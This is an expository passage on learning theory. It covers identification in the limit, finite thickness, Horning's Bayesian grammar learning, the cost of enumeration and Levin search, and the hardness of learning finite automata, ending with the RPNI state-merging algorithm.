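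Suppose that a conservative learner identified this class. We could present k *a*'s followed by no *b*'s, one *b*, two *b*'s and so on, until the learner guessed a language with a member it had not yet seen. It must eventually make such a guess, because the full stream is a text for the infinite language. Let m be the largest number of *b*'s presented by then. If program k stopped later than step m, the strings presented so far would form a language in the class. The learner's guess would be too large for that language, but no further string from it would contradict the guess, so the learner would never change it. Program k therefore either stops within m steps or never stops, and we could find out which by running it for m steps. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

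### Finite thickness and pattern languages

Finding a tell-tale for every language in a class can be hard, but Angluin also gave a quicker test. A class has *finite thickness* if each string belongs to only finitely many of its languages. If a class has finite thickness and a suitable list, a learner can identify it from positive examples. The multiples pass the test because a number n belongs only to the concepts of its divisors, and it has finitely many divisors.

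Only finitely many languages in the class contain any given string s in a language L, so only finitely many proper subsets of L in the class contain s. Each of these subsets lacks some member of L. One such missing member for each subset, together with s, forms a tell-tale for L.

Finite thickness also allows a learner that does not use tell-tales. Lange and colleagues describe one that takes every hypothesis among the first n that fits the data and guesses the intersection of these languages. Hypotheses that lack a member of the target eventually drop out, leaving the target and its supersets, whose intersection is the target. For the multiples, the example 12 leaves concepts 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12, whose intersection is the multiples of 12. After 18, only concepts 1, 2, 3 and 6 are left, and their intersection is the multiples of 6, so this is another form of the greatest common divisor method.

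If an algorithm can compute all the languages that contain a given string, the intersection learner doesn't need to store past examples, although Gold's model allows unlimited memory for them. The learner computes the candidate languages from the first example, and after that it needs only the newest example and the candidates that remain.

The standard example of a class that can be identified from positive examples is the *pattern languages*, which Angluin introduced. A pattern is a string of fixed symbols and variables, such as *axbx*, where *x* is a variable. Its language contains every string made by replacing each variable with a non-empty string, using the same string each time that variable occurs. Replacing *x* with *a* gives *aaba*, and replacing it with *ba* gives *ababba*. A replacement never makes the pattern shorter, so a string of length n can only come from a pattern of length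 n or less. There are finitely many such patterns, apart from the names of the variables, so the class has finite thickness and is identifiable.

This argument fails if variables may also be replaced with the empty string, because a short string can then come from patterns of any length. A class can be identifiable without finite thickness, so this failure did not settle whether the larger class is identifiable. Lange and colleagues recount that the question stayed open for many years, until Daniel Reidenbach proved that the larger class is not identifiable for alphabets of several sizes.

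A similar, seemingly minor change determines whether some subclasses of the regular languages are identifiable. One such subclass uses expressions built from single symbols by joining and repeating expressions, without "or". If "repeat" means one or more times, the class has finite thickness and a learner can identify it. If it means zero or more times, no learner can identify the class when the alphabet has at least two symbols. The first case shows that a class of regular languages may be identifiable even though the class of all regular languages is not.

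The test can miss identifiable classes. For example, the class of all finite languages is identifiable even though each string belongs to infinitely many of them. When a class does have finite thickness, a learner can identify both the languages in it and all unions of up to k of them, for any fixed k. With k = 2, such a union could be the numbers that are multiples of 4 or of 6. The limit on k is necessary. The class of all single-string languages plus the language of all strings has finite thickness, since each string belongs to just two of its languages. But its finite unions include every finite language and an infinite one, so by Gold's theorem the class of these unions is not identifiable from positive examples.

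### The dispute over children

Many linguists and psychologists have connected Gold's theorem with the old question of whether children are born with specific knowledge of what human languages can be like. Johnson sets out the usual argument. Children rarely learn which sentences are *not* in their language, so they have only positive examples. If they could consider any language, their task would be impossible by Gold's theorem. But children do learn their languages, so something must restrict the languages they consider, and this restriction must be innate.

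Critics of the argument have often misread the theorem. Terrence Deacon, like Elman and colleagues, attributed the result to the complexity of individual languages. Jesse Prinz attributed it to the huge number of possible grammars, but the sets of multiples form an infinite class that is easy to identify.

Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and Roberta Golinkoff objected that Gold's learner has no biases, and Fiona Cowie objected that children do not test every possible grammar. Johnson replies that Gold's theorem covers every learner, whatever its biases and limits. He suspects these critics had the enumeration learner in mind, but Gold used that learner only to show that some classes are identifiable.

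Noam Chomsky raised a different objection, that later work using Gold's model deals with sets of sentences, whereas linguists care about the speaker's mental state and the structure of sentences. Johnson answers that a hypothesis can stand for a state of the brain, and that examples can include structure. Two grammars might both produce *aaaa*, with one building it as [[aa]aa] and the other as [a[aa]a]. If the examples contain the brackets, the two grammars define different languages.

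Johnson nevertheless rejects the argument for innate knowledge because it uses "learnable" in two senses. Gold's sense requires learning even from misleading streams, while the everyday sense requires learning only in normal surroundings. Johnson compares this to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which no accurate calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic. That limit causes no trouble for actual calculators, because the problem cases don't come up in normal use.

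Setting I-languages aside, the most promising objection is that children can learn from what they don't hear. Prinz suggested that children predict what they will hear and treat a failed prediction as evidence against a rule. Johnson replies that a child who does this is still a learner in Gold's sense and must fail on the same classes of languages. This is correct for Gold's streams, where an adversary can withhold a sentence for an arbitrarily long time. It is less convincing for ordinary speech, where a common kind of sentence is unlikely to stay absent for years, so its absence is informative.

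### Random sentences

Horning (1969), in *A Study of Grammatical Inference*, showed that positive examples can be enough if they are random. His hypotheses are *stochastic grammars*, whose rules have probabilities, so each grammar generates each sentence with some probability. He assumed that the target grammar generates the sentences independently, and that every grammar has a known *prior probability*, which is how likely it is to be the target before any data arrive. Simpler grammars can have higher priors.

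The learner scores each grammar G after the sentences x₁, …, xₙ by Bayes' rule:

score(G) = P(G) × P(x₁ | G) × P(x₂ | G) × … × P(xₙ | G)

P(G) is the prior, and each other factor is the probability that G produces one of the observed sentences. The grammar with the highest score is the most probable one given the data. A grammar that is too large still fits every sentence, but it gives some of its probability to strings that never occur, so its score falls faster than the correct grammar's as sentences accumulate.

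One of Horning's examples has ten strings with 32 symbols in total: *b*, *bb*, *aa*, *baa*, *aba*, *baba*, *abba*, *bbaba*, *bbaa* and *aabb*. Each string has an even number of *a*'s. One grammar generates all non-empty strings over {a, b} and has a prior of 2⁻¹⁵. It has four equally likely options at each symbol, since it can write *a* or *b* and then stop or continue. The other grammar generates only the strings with an even number of *a*'s. It is more complex and has a prior of 2⁻²³, but it has only three options at each symbol because it can't stop when the number of *a*'s is odd.

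The second grammar's prior is 256 times smaller, but each symbol in the data raises its probability relative to the first by a factor of 4/3. It becomes the more probable grammar at 20 symbols, and after 32 it is about 39 times as probable. The learner abandons the larger language because strings with an odd number of *a*'s never appear, even though no string is ever inconsistent with it. This absence is the kind of evidence Prinz had in mind.

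Horning's procedure still works by enumeration. It lists the grammars roughly in order of decreasing prior, finds the first one that can produce every sentence so far, and computes that grammar's score. A grammar's score is its prior multiplied by factors that are never greater than 1, so no grammar with a prior below the computed score can do better. The procedure therefore has to score only finitely many grammars before it picks the best.

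Horning proved that the probability of a wrong guess approaches zero as the number of sentences grows. If several grammars produce the same sentences with the same probabilities, the correct answer is the one with the highest prior. Inaccurate priors can delay success but don't prevent it, as long as the target's prior is not zero. This guarantee is weaker than Gold's in one respect, because misleading streams become improbable but remain possible. It also requires some grammar on the list to match the target's probabilities, not just its set of sentences.

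Horning called the assumption that sentences are independent "the really strong condition". He thought it almost certainly valid for pictures of particle tracks in bubble chambers, and perhaps a good approximation for speech recognition. He said independence is not strictly necessary if the relative frequencies converge in the right way. Conversation might satisfy this weaker condition, but that is an empirical question.

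Horning's result refutes the claim that positive examples could never be enough for children without a restriction like the one in the innateness argument. It doesn't show that children learn this way, and his procedure would be a poor model of how they do. Just to learn the grammar for strings with an even number of *a*'s, it must consider between several hundred and a few thousand grammars, of which only about 20 fit the ten strings. The number it must consider grows exponentially with the complexity of the target.

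### When part of the language never appears

Gold's streams may be misleading, but every member of the target eventually appears. Kleinberg and Wei (2025) drop this assumption in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration*. Their adversary chooses a target K and any infinite subset C of K, and presents only the members of C. Much of their work concerns generation in the limit, where the learner only has to produce new members of K, but they also ask what identification can mean on such data.

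The learner cannot be expected to find K exactly, because C may lie inside two different languages, and the data are then the same whichever one is the target. Kleinberg and Wei instead require that, from some point on, every guess M satisfies C ⊆ M ⊆ K, so that M contains everything the adversary will ever present and nothing outside the target. If the adversary presents all of K, then C = K and M must equal K, which is Gold's criterion.

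The learner needs a wider choice of guesses for this. Suppose the class contains the multiples of each prime number, and the adversary presents the multiples of 6. The target could be the multiples of 2 or the multiples of 3, and each contains numbers that the other doesn't. Kleinberg and Wei allow the learner to guess the intersection of finitely many languages. The intersection here is the multiples of 6, which all belong to the target in either case.

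The class of all multiples is also identifiable in this sense, and the greatest common divisor method still works. If the target is the multiples of 6 but the adversary presents only multiples of 12, the computed divisor might settle at 12. The multiples of 12 contain everything presented and lie inside the target, as required.

Other classes can be identified from complete data but not from partial data. One is the earlier class of languages that each contain all positive whole numbers except one. The adversary can present only even numbers. It first holds back 2, as if the target were every number except 2, until the learner's guess leaves out 2. It then presents 2 and does the same with the smallest even number not yet presented, and so on. Over the whole sequence it presents every even number, which is consistent with the target being every number except 1. But the learner's guess has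 left out some even number infinitely often, so the learner never settles on a set that contains all the data.

Kleinberg and Wei generalise this argument. Let C be an infinite part of some language in the class. Identification fails if, for every finite subset F of C, the class has a language that contains F and infinitely many members of C, but not all of C. The adversary can then keep pretending that one of these languages is the target. This condition resembles the absence of a tell-tale, but it rules out many more classes because C can be any infinite part of any language in the class.

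Identification is harder from partial data, but it depends less on single strings. Suppose a class contains every language made up of all the positive whole numbers except one, and the language made up of all the positive whole numbers together with −1. With complete data, this class is identifiable, because −1 is a tell-tale for the last language. If we delete −1 from that language, the class becomes the unidentifiable one from the discussion of Gold's theorem. Kleinberg and Wei prove that in their model of partial data, deleting finitely many strings from all the languages never changes whether the class is identifiable. A learner can ignore those strings when it forms its guess and then add back the ones it has seen.

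## Counting the cost of enumeration

Identification in the limit doesn't bound how many wrong guesses the learner makes, how many examples it needs, or how much computation it does. A learner can do well on one of these measures and very badly on another. Suppose the target is at position 10²⁰ on the list. The halving algorithm makes at most 266 wrong predictions on any stream, but it has to run an enormous number of hypotheses to make its predictions. The enumeration learner may need only one mind change, if a single example refutes every earlier hypothesis, but it still has to test all 10²⁰ hypotheses up to the target.

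### Wrong guesses and examples

The target's position on the list limits the number of mind changes, but not the number of examples the learner needs. Suppose the target is the multiples of 6 and the stream begins with a million copies of 12, all marked "in". Gold's model allows such repeats. The first copy leaves concepts 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12, and the other copies rule out nothing more, so the learner keeps guessing concept 1. An adversary can make this delay as long as it likes, even without repeats, by presenting 24, 36, 48 and so on, which belong to all six concepts.

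No other learner can avoid the problem, because the stream could begin the same way for any of the six concepts. This is also why no learner can meet a fixed deadline. We can therefore say how many examples a learner needs only if we also say where they come from. A helpful teacher might choose them, as with characteristic samples, or they might be random.

With random examples, the number can be quite small. Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, consider a learner that goes through all programs in order of length and returns the first one that fits m random examples. Suppose that some program of L symbols computes the target, and that the programming language has an alphabet Σ with |Σ| symbols. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the returned program mislabels at most this fraction of new examples:

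(L ln |Σ| + ln(2L²/δ)) / m

For a program of 20 symbols from an alphabet of 10, about 1,150 examples are enough for an error of at most 5 percent with 99 percent probability. It is practical to collect that many examples, but not to search through the possible programs one by one.

### Counting the candidates

There are |Σ|ᴸ strings of L symbols, and in the worst case the learner has to try nearly all of them. The table gives the number of candidates for some small problems and the time a computer would need at a billion candidates a second.

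| Hypotheses | Candidates | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Programs of 20 symbols, alphabet of 10 | 10²⁰ | 3,200 years |
| Programs of 10 symbols, alphabet of 128 | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 37,000 years |
| Automata over {a, b} with 10 states | 10²³ | 3.2 million years |
| Multiples of k, for k of up to 30 digits | 10³⁰ | 32 trillion years |

Faster computers help very little. With an alphabet of 10 symbols, a computer a thousand times faster can search programs only three symbols longer in the same time.

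The figure for automata comes from counting the entries in their tables. An automaton over {a, b} with s states needs a next state for each combination of state and letter, which makes 2s entries with s possible values each. Each state also either accepts or does not. If the first state is always the start state, this gives s²ˢ × 2ˢ automata. Many of them differ only in how they number their states, so a program could skip the duplicates. For 10 states, this would leave fewer than 3 × 10¹⁷ automata and cut the search to less than nine years, but for 20 states more than 10³⁸ would remain.

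In the last row, concept k is at position k, so the list grows tenfold with each extra digit of k. The bound of k − 1 mind changes is therefore exponential in the length of the number that the learner has to find. This class is easy to learn by taking greatest common divisors instead. Euclid's algorithm finds the greatest common divisor of two 40-digit numbers in at most 200 divisions, and for two random multiples of k the result is k itself about 61 percent of the time. The 32 trillion years come from going down the list, which a learner that uses the structure of the class doesn't have to do.

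### Testing each candidate

The learner also has to test candidates against past data. With m examples, Singhal and colleagues estimate that the search takes time on the order of m × |Σ|ᴸ in total. This is a worst case, since the learner can drop a candidate at its first wrong label. If a wrong candidate mislabels half of all examples, the learner rejects it after about two tests on average. Early rejection can therefore remove most of the factor m, but not the exponential factor.

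A single test can also take a long time. Some hypotheses are slow to label a string, and a program from a general programming language may never stop. Singhal and colleagues give each run a fixed time limit and reject any program that exceeds it. The learner then has to run every program that loops forever for the full limit before rejecting it. If the limit is too short, the learner also rejects the correct program, so it has to raise the limit as it goes, as with Papazov and Flammarion's counter. It still has to decide how to divide its time among the programs.

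### Levin's universal search

Leonid Levin published a general solution to this problem in 1973. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, introduces it with an example of two algorithms. If we don't know which is faster on a given problem, we can run both in parallel, each at half speed, and stop when one finishes. This takes at most twice as long as running the faster algorithm alone.

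Levin's search divides its running time among all programs. It can't give infinitely many programs equal shares, so it gives a program of l bits the fraction 2⁻ˡ. These fractions add up to at most 1 if no program is the beginning of another, which a suitable encoding ensures. Most programs print something useless, so the search checks every output and continues until one is a solution.

On an ordinary computer, the search can run the programs one after another in rounds. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) describes a schedule that doubles the time budget each round. The table shows how many steps each program gets in the first four rounds.

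| Budget | 1-bit programs | 2-bit programs | 3-bit programs | 4-bit programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | none | none | none |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | none | none |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | none |
| 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Every program that halts eventually gets a round long enough to finish, and a program that never halts uses only its own share of the running time. Suppose that a program of l bits can find a solution, and that running it and checking its answer takes T steps. Levin's search then finds a solution in at most 2ˡ × T steps, according to *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002). Running the programs in rounds adds a small constant factor. Because 2ˡ is the same for every instance of the problem, the search takes at most a constant factor longer than the fastest program, whichever that is.

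For a learner, a solution could be any hypothesis that fits the examples so far. Levin's search is then slower than any method of finding such a hypothesis by at most a constant factor, which depends on the length of that method's program. Suppose a program that finds k by Euclid's algorithm is 200 bits long, so the constant is 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰. For a 30-digit k, going down the list is much faster. For a 100-digit k, the list has up to 10¹⁰⁰ entries and Levin's search is more than 10³⁰ times faster, although neither would finish in practice.

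The guarantee for Levin's search covers only solutions that we can check, and we can check that a hypothesis fits the data but not that it is correct. This does no harm with the multiples, because labelled data eventually rule out every candidate except k. With automata, however, a short program can quickly build an automaton that accepts exactly the strings marked "in" so far, which always fits the data. If the correct automaton takes more bits to describe than this program, Levin's search may return a new automaton that memorises the strings each time and never identify the target. To keep Gold's guarantee, the learner has to search through the hypotheses themselves in a fixed order, as the enumeration learner does.

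The constant is also enormous for all but the shortest programs. Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, points out that Levin's search may be extremely slow even on problems that a program of about 10 bytes solves quickly. Ten bytes are 80 bits, so if such a program took a microsecond, the bound for Levin's search would be about 38 billion years.

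Trevisan proves that no schedule can keep the slowdown polynomial in the length of the program unless P = NP, which would mean that polynomial time is enough to find a solution whenever it is enough to check one. Most computer scientists believe that P does not equal NP. The proof uses the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. For any formula that has a solution, some program contains the solution and prints it. This program is about as long as the formula and runs very quickly. A universal search with only a polynomial slowdown would therefore solve every such formula in polynomial time, which would imply that P = NP.

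Hutter found a way to remove the large multiplier. His algorithm searches through proofs for programs that provably solve the problem within some time limit, and spends most of its time running the one with the best limit found so far. It takes at most five times as long as any such program's time limit, plus time for computing that limit and a constant for finding the proof. But this constant grows exponentially with the length of the proof. For a proof of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters, it exceeds 10³⁰² steps. Hutter calls the constants "tremendous", though he notes that other researchers have, with some care, applied Levin's search successfully.

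Levin is less pessimistic. In a 2021 talk, published as *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, he recalls that the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov found Levin's idea of optimality too abstract. Levin agrees that the theory ignores constant factors, but he doubts that they have to be enormous. He argues that human brains evolved for "jumping in trees", yet people prove difficult theorems, so they must have fairly efficient and general methods of guessing. Each unnecessary bit in a program doubles the search time, so the speed of the search depends heavily on how briefly the programming language can express useful ideas. This seems a good reason to think that a better language could make the search much faster, but the argument doesn't supply that language. Levin describes it as "just a feeling" that the brain has such a language built in. He leaves open whether these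 search problems have an algorithm that no other can beat by a factor of ten on infinitely many instances.

Ray Solomonoff had proposed an even more general method in 1964, for predicting the next symbol in a sequence. His predictor considers every program that could have produced the data so far, and gives a program of l bits a weight of about 2⁻ˡ. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains that its predictions converge to the true probabilities for data from any computable source. The total squared error over an infinite sequence is at most the length of the shortest description of the source, according to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*. But unlike Levin's search, which is slow but can run on a computer, Solomonoff's predictor is incomputable, because computing its predictions would require knowing what every program eventually prints. A program can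 only approach them in the limit, and *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) notes that its estimates need not improve at every step. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) reports Solomonoff's proof that any predictor with the same error bound must be incomputable. The reason is similar to the earlier diagonal argument against predictors that always give an answer.

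### Why polynomial time per guess means little

Requiring each guess to take only polynomial time in the amount of data seen so far excludes almost no impractical learners. Leonard Pitt showed in 1989 that any slow learner can meet this requirement by repeating old guesses while it computes a new one. Papazov and Flammarion's learner meets it in much the same way, by postponing its computation.

Lange and colleagues give a general construction. Take any learner M that identifies a class, however slow it is. A new learner does the following after n examples:

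1. Run M on the first example, on the first two, and so on up to all n, for at most n steps each.
2. Among the runs that have finished, take the one that used the most examples and output its guess.
3. If no run has finished, output an arbitrary hypothesis.

The new learner takes about n² steps per guess. Each of M's runs finishes eventually, so the new learner produces M's guesses after a delay and settles on the same correct hypothesis. Suppose M needs 2ᵐ steps to form a guess from m examples. The new learner will have seen about a million examples before it can output the guess that M bases on the first 20. It meets the time limit by ignoring most of the examples it has seen, and it does no less computation than M.

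Requiring every guess to fit all the data so far does not always stop a learner from stalling while it computes. With only positive examples, the learner can guess the language of all strings in the meantime, if its hypotheses include that language. With labelled examples the requirement has more effect, but it also excludes some good learners. Lange and colleagues describe a fast learner for the pattern languages that ignores every string longer than its current guess. Its guesses sometimes conflict with the data, yet it always identifies the target. If P ≠ NP, no learner that takes polynomial time per guess and always fits labelled data can identify this class using patterns as hypotheses.

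Lange and colleagues present a proof by Martin Kummer that no learner can identify the class of all polynomial-time decidable languages from labelled examples if it must always fit the data and work within a fixed polynomial time bound. Suppose such a learner existed and took at most about nᶜ steps per guess, where n is the total length of the data and c is fixed. For any target language, there would be some finite set of examples after which no further correct example changed the learner's guess. We could then test a new string by adding it to these examples with the label "in". The guess would stay the same if the string belonged to the target, and would have to change to fit the false label if it didn't. The learner would therefore decide membership in every language of the class within about nᶜ steps, which is impossible because some of these languages need a higher power of n.

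### Stricter definitions

Researchers have proposed several ways to exclude learners that delay. Robert Daley and Carl Smith measured the total computation a learner does until it settles on its final guess. But Lange and colleagues explain that it is hard to set a limit on this total. If the limit depends only on the size of the target, no learner can meet it on every stream, because an adversary can delay the useful examples. If it also depends on the length of the examples, a slow learner can meet it by waiting until it has seen enough long ones.

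A limit on mind changes also fails, because a learner can keep a guess that the data have already refuted. Pitt therefore counted *implicit errors of prediction*, which are the steps at which a new example contradicts the current guess. Yokomori (1995), in *On Polynomial-Time Learnability in the Limit of Strictly Deterministic Automata*, states the resulting definition as follows. For a target of size n, such as an automaton with n states, the learner must meet two conditions:

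- The time for each guess is at most polynomial in n and the total length of the data so far.
- The number of implicit errors is at most polynomial in n alone.

With labelled examples, a learner can no longer keep a wrong guess without making errors, because the adversary can keep presenting examples that contradict it. Suppose the enumeration learner for the multiples of k sees 1, 2, 3 and so on, all marked "out". Each number below k contradicts its current guess, so for a 30-digit k it makes at least 10²⁹ errors. The halving algorithm makes few errors but takes too long to compute each prediction.

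Pitt's definition is so demanding that, according to Yokomori, even the automata that accept only finite languages do not satisfy it, and he knew of no non-trivial class that did. He also proves that, with positive examples, it excludes every class that contains an infinite chain of languages in which each is a proper subset of the one before. The multiples of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on form such a chain. Suppose the target is the multiples of 1, and the learner can identify every language in the chain. An adversary presents multiples of 1,024 until the learner guesses the multiples of 1,024. It then presents 512, which contradicts the guess, and continues with multiples of 512 until the learner guesses those. Repeating this down to 1 forces at least 10 errors before the learner reaches the target. The adversary could have started with any power of 2, so no limit on errors that depends only on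 the size of the target can hold.

The definition therefore rules out even the greatest common divisor learner, which is fast by ordinary standards. Yokomori relaxes it by letting the number of errors allowed also depend on the length of the longest example so far. The greatest common divisor learner meets this standard because every error at least halves its guess, so after a first example of 1,024 it can make at most 10 errors. A stricter version also requires every guess to be a subset of the target, which stops a learner from guessing the language of all strings while it waits. The greatest common divisor learner satisfies this version too, and Yokomori proves that a restricted class of automata does as well.

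Colin de la Higuera's 1997 definition, *identification in the limit from polynomial time and data*, ignores the order of examples. Given any set of examples, the learner must return a hypothesis in time polynomial in their total length. For labelled data, the usual form also requires the hypothesis to fit the examples. Each target must have a characteristic sample whose total length is polynomial in the size of the target's description, and the learner must return a correct hypothesis whenever its examples include this sample. A learner can therefore no longer gain time by waiting for more data. The adversary can still withhold part of the sample, but the learner doesn't have to be correct until it has all of it.

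The result depends on how the target is described. Padding the descriptions with useless symbols would make a slow learner look efficient, because it would be allowed more data and time. Very short descriptions cause the opposite problem. For example, a grammar can replace the symbol N₀ with two copies of N₁, each N₁ with two copies of N₂, and so on up to N₃₀, which it replaces with the letter *a*. This grammar has 31 rules and generates a single string of more than a billion *a*'s. Any characteristic sample that identifies it from positive examples must contain that string. With n in place of 30, the string has 2ⁿ letters, which is exponential in the size of the grammar. Context-free grammars therefore fail the definition, even though a learner that saw the string and found the short grammar would have done very well.

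Later researchers tried to correct this by comparing the characteristic sample with the smallest set of strings whose derivations use every rule of the grammar. For the grammar above, this set contains only the long string, so the sample is no longer too large. But other classes fail this test. Suppose each language consists of all strings of at most 2ⁿ *a*'s, and its grammar starts with 2ⁿ copies of a symbol that can become either *a* or nothing. For any n, the derivations of the empty string and *a* use every rule, but the learner still needs a longer string to find n. The survey *Efficiency in the identification in the limit learning paradigm* describes the best way to build efficiency into Gold's model as an open problem.

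## Finding classes that can be identified exactly in polynomial time

The learner for the multiples of k doesn't need to enumerate concepts because it computes its guess directly from the examples. Suppose the first positive examples are 8,580 and 3,822. Euclid's algorithm divides the larger number by the smaller and keeps the remainder, 936. It then divides 3,822 by 936, which leaves 78, and 936 by 78, which leaves 0, so the greatest common divisor is 78. Every remainder is a multiple of k, because subtracting one multiple of k from another gives a multiple of k. Any concept that contains both examples must therefore contain 78, so the multiples of 78 are the smallest concept that fits, and the learner finds it with three divisions instead of searching past 77 other concepts.

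*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) describes a similar shortcut for concepts defined by lists of conditions. Suppose each item has 10 yes-or-no attributes, and a concept contains the items that meet every condition on its list. Each condition involves at most two attributes, such as "red or not round". There are at most 441 possible conditions, but they can form up to 2⁴⁴¹ lists, more than 10¹³². The learner starts with all the possible conditions on its list and removes each one that a member of the concept fails to meet. It never removes a condition that the concept requires, so it never wrongly accepts an item. Each time it wrongly rejects an item, it removes at least one condition, so it makes at most 441 wrong predictions.

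Angluin points out that this learner makes the same predictions as the halving algorithm. If an item fails some remaining condition, at least half of the remaining lists reject it, because each list without that condition can be paired with one that includes it. The learner therefore gets the majority vote of an enormous number of hypotheses without listing them.

Regular languages have no equally simple method, because the smallest regular language that contains a finite set of positive examples is just that set. Even with labelled examples, finding a small automaton that fits can be very hard.

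### The difficulty of fitting automata

A learner can easily find some automaton that fits the examples by building a *prefix tree*, which has a state for every beginning of every example, and labelling the states where the examples end. But this tree only stores the data. An enumeration learner that lists automata in order of size always guesses a smallest one that fits, and Gold and Angluin proved in 1978 that finding such an automaton is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no program can compute this learner's guesses in polynomial time.

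Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara (2026), in *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string*, present a short proof of this kind by Zhang. It starts from the NP-hard problem of colouring the points of a network with K colours so that linked points always differ. The proof turns the network into labelled strings, using one letter for each point and one for each link:

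- The empty string is in the language.
- Each point's letter on its own is out.
- For a link e between points i and j, where i has the lower number, the string *ie* is in and *je* is out.

If an automaton reached the same state after *i* and after *j*, it would also reach the same state after *ie* and *je*, so it could not accept one and reject the other. Linked points must therefore lead to different states, and these states can serve as colours. These states all reject, while the start state accepts, so an automaton with K + 1 states gives a colouring with K colours. Any colouring with K colours also gives an automaton with K + 1 states. For example, three points that are all linked to each other need three colours, so the smallest automaton for their strings has four states.

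More regular data do not necessarily make the problem easier. Boris Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin found a polynomial-time method for samples that label every string up to some length. But Pitt and Warmuth (1993), in *The Minimum Consistent DFA Problem Cannot be Approximated within any Polynomial*, report Angluin's proof that the problem is NP-hard again if even a small fraction of those strings is missing. Dumitru and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard even if the sample consists of all the prefixes of one binary string. Such a sample can be collected by watching a machine during a single run and recording after each symbol whether it is in an accepting state.

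Accepting a somewhat larger automaton doesn't help either. Let m be the number of states in the smallest automaton that fits. Pitt and Warmuth prove that, for any constant c, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find one with fewer than mᶜ states, unless P = NP. This holds even if the learner may answer with a regular expression or a *nondeterministic automaton*, which can have several possible next states and accepts a string if at least one path ends in an accepting state. *Pre-Reduction Graph Products* (Chalermsook, Laekhanukit and Nanongkai, 2014) strengthens the result for ordinary automata. For a sample of size n, it is NP-hard to guarantee an automaton within a factor n^(1−ε) of the smallest, for any ε > 0. The prefix tree, which just memorises the data, is already within a factor proportional to n, so no polynomial-time method can guarantee a much better factor unless P = NP.

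All these results assume that P ≠ NP, as Dumitru and colleagues still did in January 2026. They would become unconditional if P ≠ NP were proved, and would stop applying only if P = NP were proved.

### Predicting without an automaton

A learner that cannot find a small automaton might still predict labels correctly. The form of hypothesis a learner may use can determine whether a problem is hard or easy. In PAC learning, for example, it is NP-hard to learn rules of the form "(p and q) or (r and s)" if the learner must answer in the same form. But each rule is equivalent to "(p or r) and (p or s) and (q or r) and (q or s)", which is a list of conditions, and a learner can find such a list in polynomial time.

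In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, Kearns and Valiant (1994) prove that changing the hypotheses cannot make finite automata learnable in polynomial time if certain codes are secure. In public-key cryptography, anybody can encrypt a message, but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it quickly. An eavesdropper can make her own examples of decryption by encrypting as many messages as she likes and pairing each result with the original. If she could learn to decrypt from these examples, she would have broken the code.

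To turn this into a result about automata, Kearns and Valiant need decryption to be simple enough for a small automaton with the key built in. They therefore add extra numbers to each example, such as the encrypted number squared, then squared again, and so on. Anyone can compute these numbers, so they reveal nothing secret, but they allow a small logical formula containing the key to decrypt the message. Pitt and Warmuth had shown that a fast learner for small automata could be used to learn small formulas quickly too.

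If a polynomial-time learner could predict how any small automaton labels random strings even slightly better than by guessing, whatever the distribution of the strings, it could also break RSA encryption and factor *Blum integers*, which are products of two primes that each leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. This holds even if each automaton accepts strings of only one length and the learner's hypothesis can be any polynomial-time program.

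The assumption that these problems are hard is less secure than it was. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at both companies had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms. According to a Financial Times report relayed by Bloomingbit that month, the findings do not break RSA-2048, a common version of RSA. RSA-2048 uses only one key size, though, and Kearns and Valiant's result requires factoring to take more than polynomial time as the numbers grow. Nobody has publicly refuted that assumption for ordinary computers.

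The result could still hold if someone found a fast factoring method. Kearns and Valiant's general theorem allows any public-key code in place of RSA, as long as the class to be learned can express the code's decryption. The newer post-quantum codes, which the joint statement describes as unaffected, are natural candidates, but someone would still have to show that small automata can express their decryption.

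### Characteristic samples and state merging

These results rule out learners that must succeed on every sample, or on random examples from every distribution. They leave open what a learner can do with good data. In *Characteristic Sets for Polynomial Grammatical Inference* (1997), de la Higuera proposed a definition that requires success only on data that include a characteristic sample of polynomial length. He shows that this corresponds to a model of teaching by Sally Goldman and David Mathias, in which a teacher chooses the examples and an adversary then adds further correct ones. The adversary prevents the teacher and learner from relying on a code in which, say, the length of the first string gives the target's position on a list.

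Regular languages meet this standard. The best-known learner for them is RPNI (regular positive and negative inference), which José Oncina and Pedro García published in 1992. It starts with the prefix tree of the positive examples and makes it smaller by merging states:

1. Take the states in order of the strings that lead to them, shorter strings first and alphabetically within each length. Keep the start state.
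2. Try to merge the next state with each state kept so far, in order. If the merged state has two next states for the same symbol, merge those too, and repeat until no such conflict remains.
3. If the resulting automaton accepts a negative example, undo the merge and try the next one. If every merge fails, keep the state as a separate one.
4. Continue until no states are left to consider.

Suppose the target is Even-b, the strings with an even number of *b*'s. The positive examples are the empty string, *a*, *bb* and *bab*, and the only negative example is *b*. The tree has six states: the start, *a*, *b*, *ba*, *bb* and *bab*. The states *b* and *ba* are not accepting.

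| Merge tried | What follows | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| *a* with the start | *a* leads from the start back to itself | Keep the merge |
| *b* with the start | All states merge into one, which accepts *b* | Undo it and keep *b* as a separate state |
| *ba* with the start | *bab* has to merge with *b*, so *b* becomes accepting | Undo it |
| *ba* with *b* | *bab* has to merge with *bb* | Keep the merge |
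| *bb* with the start | A second *b* leads back to the start | Keep the merge |

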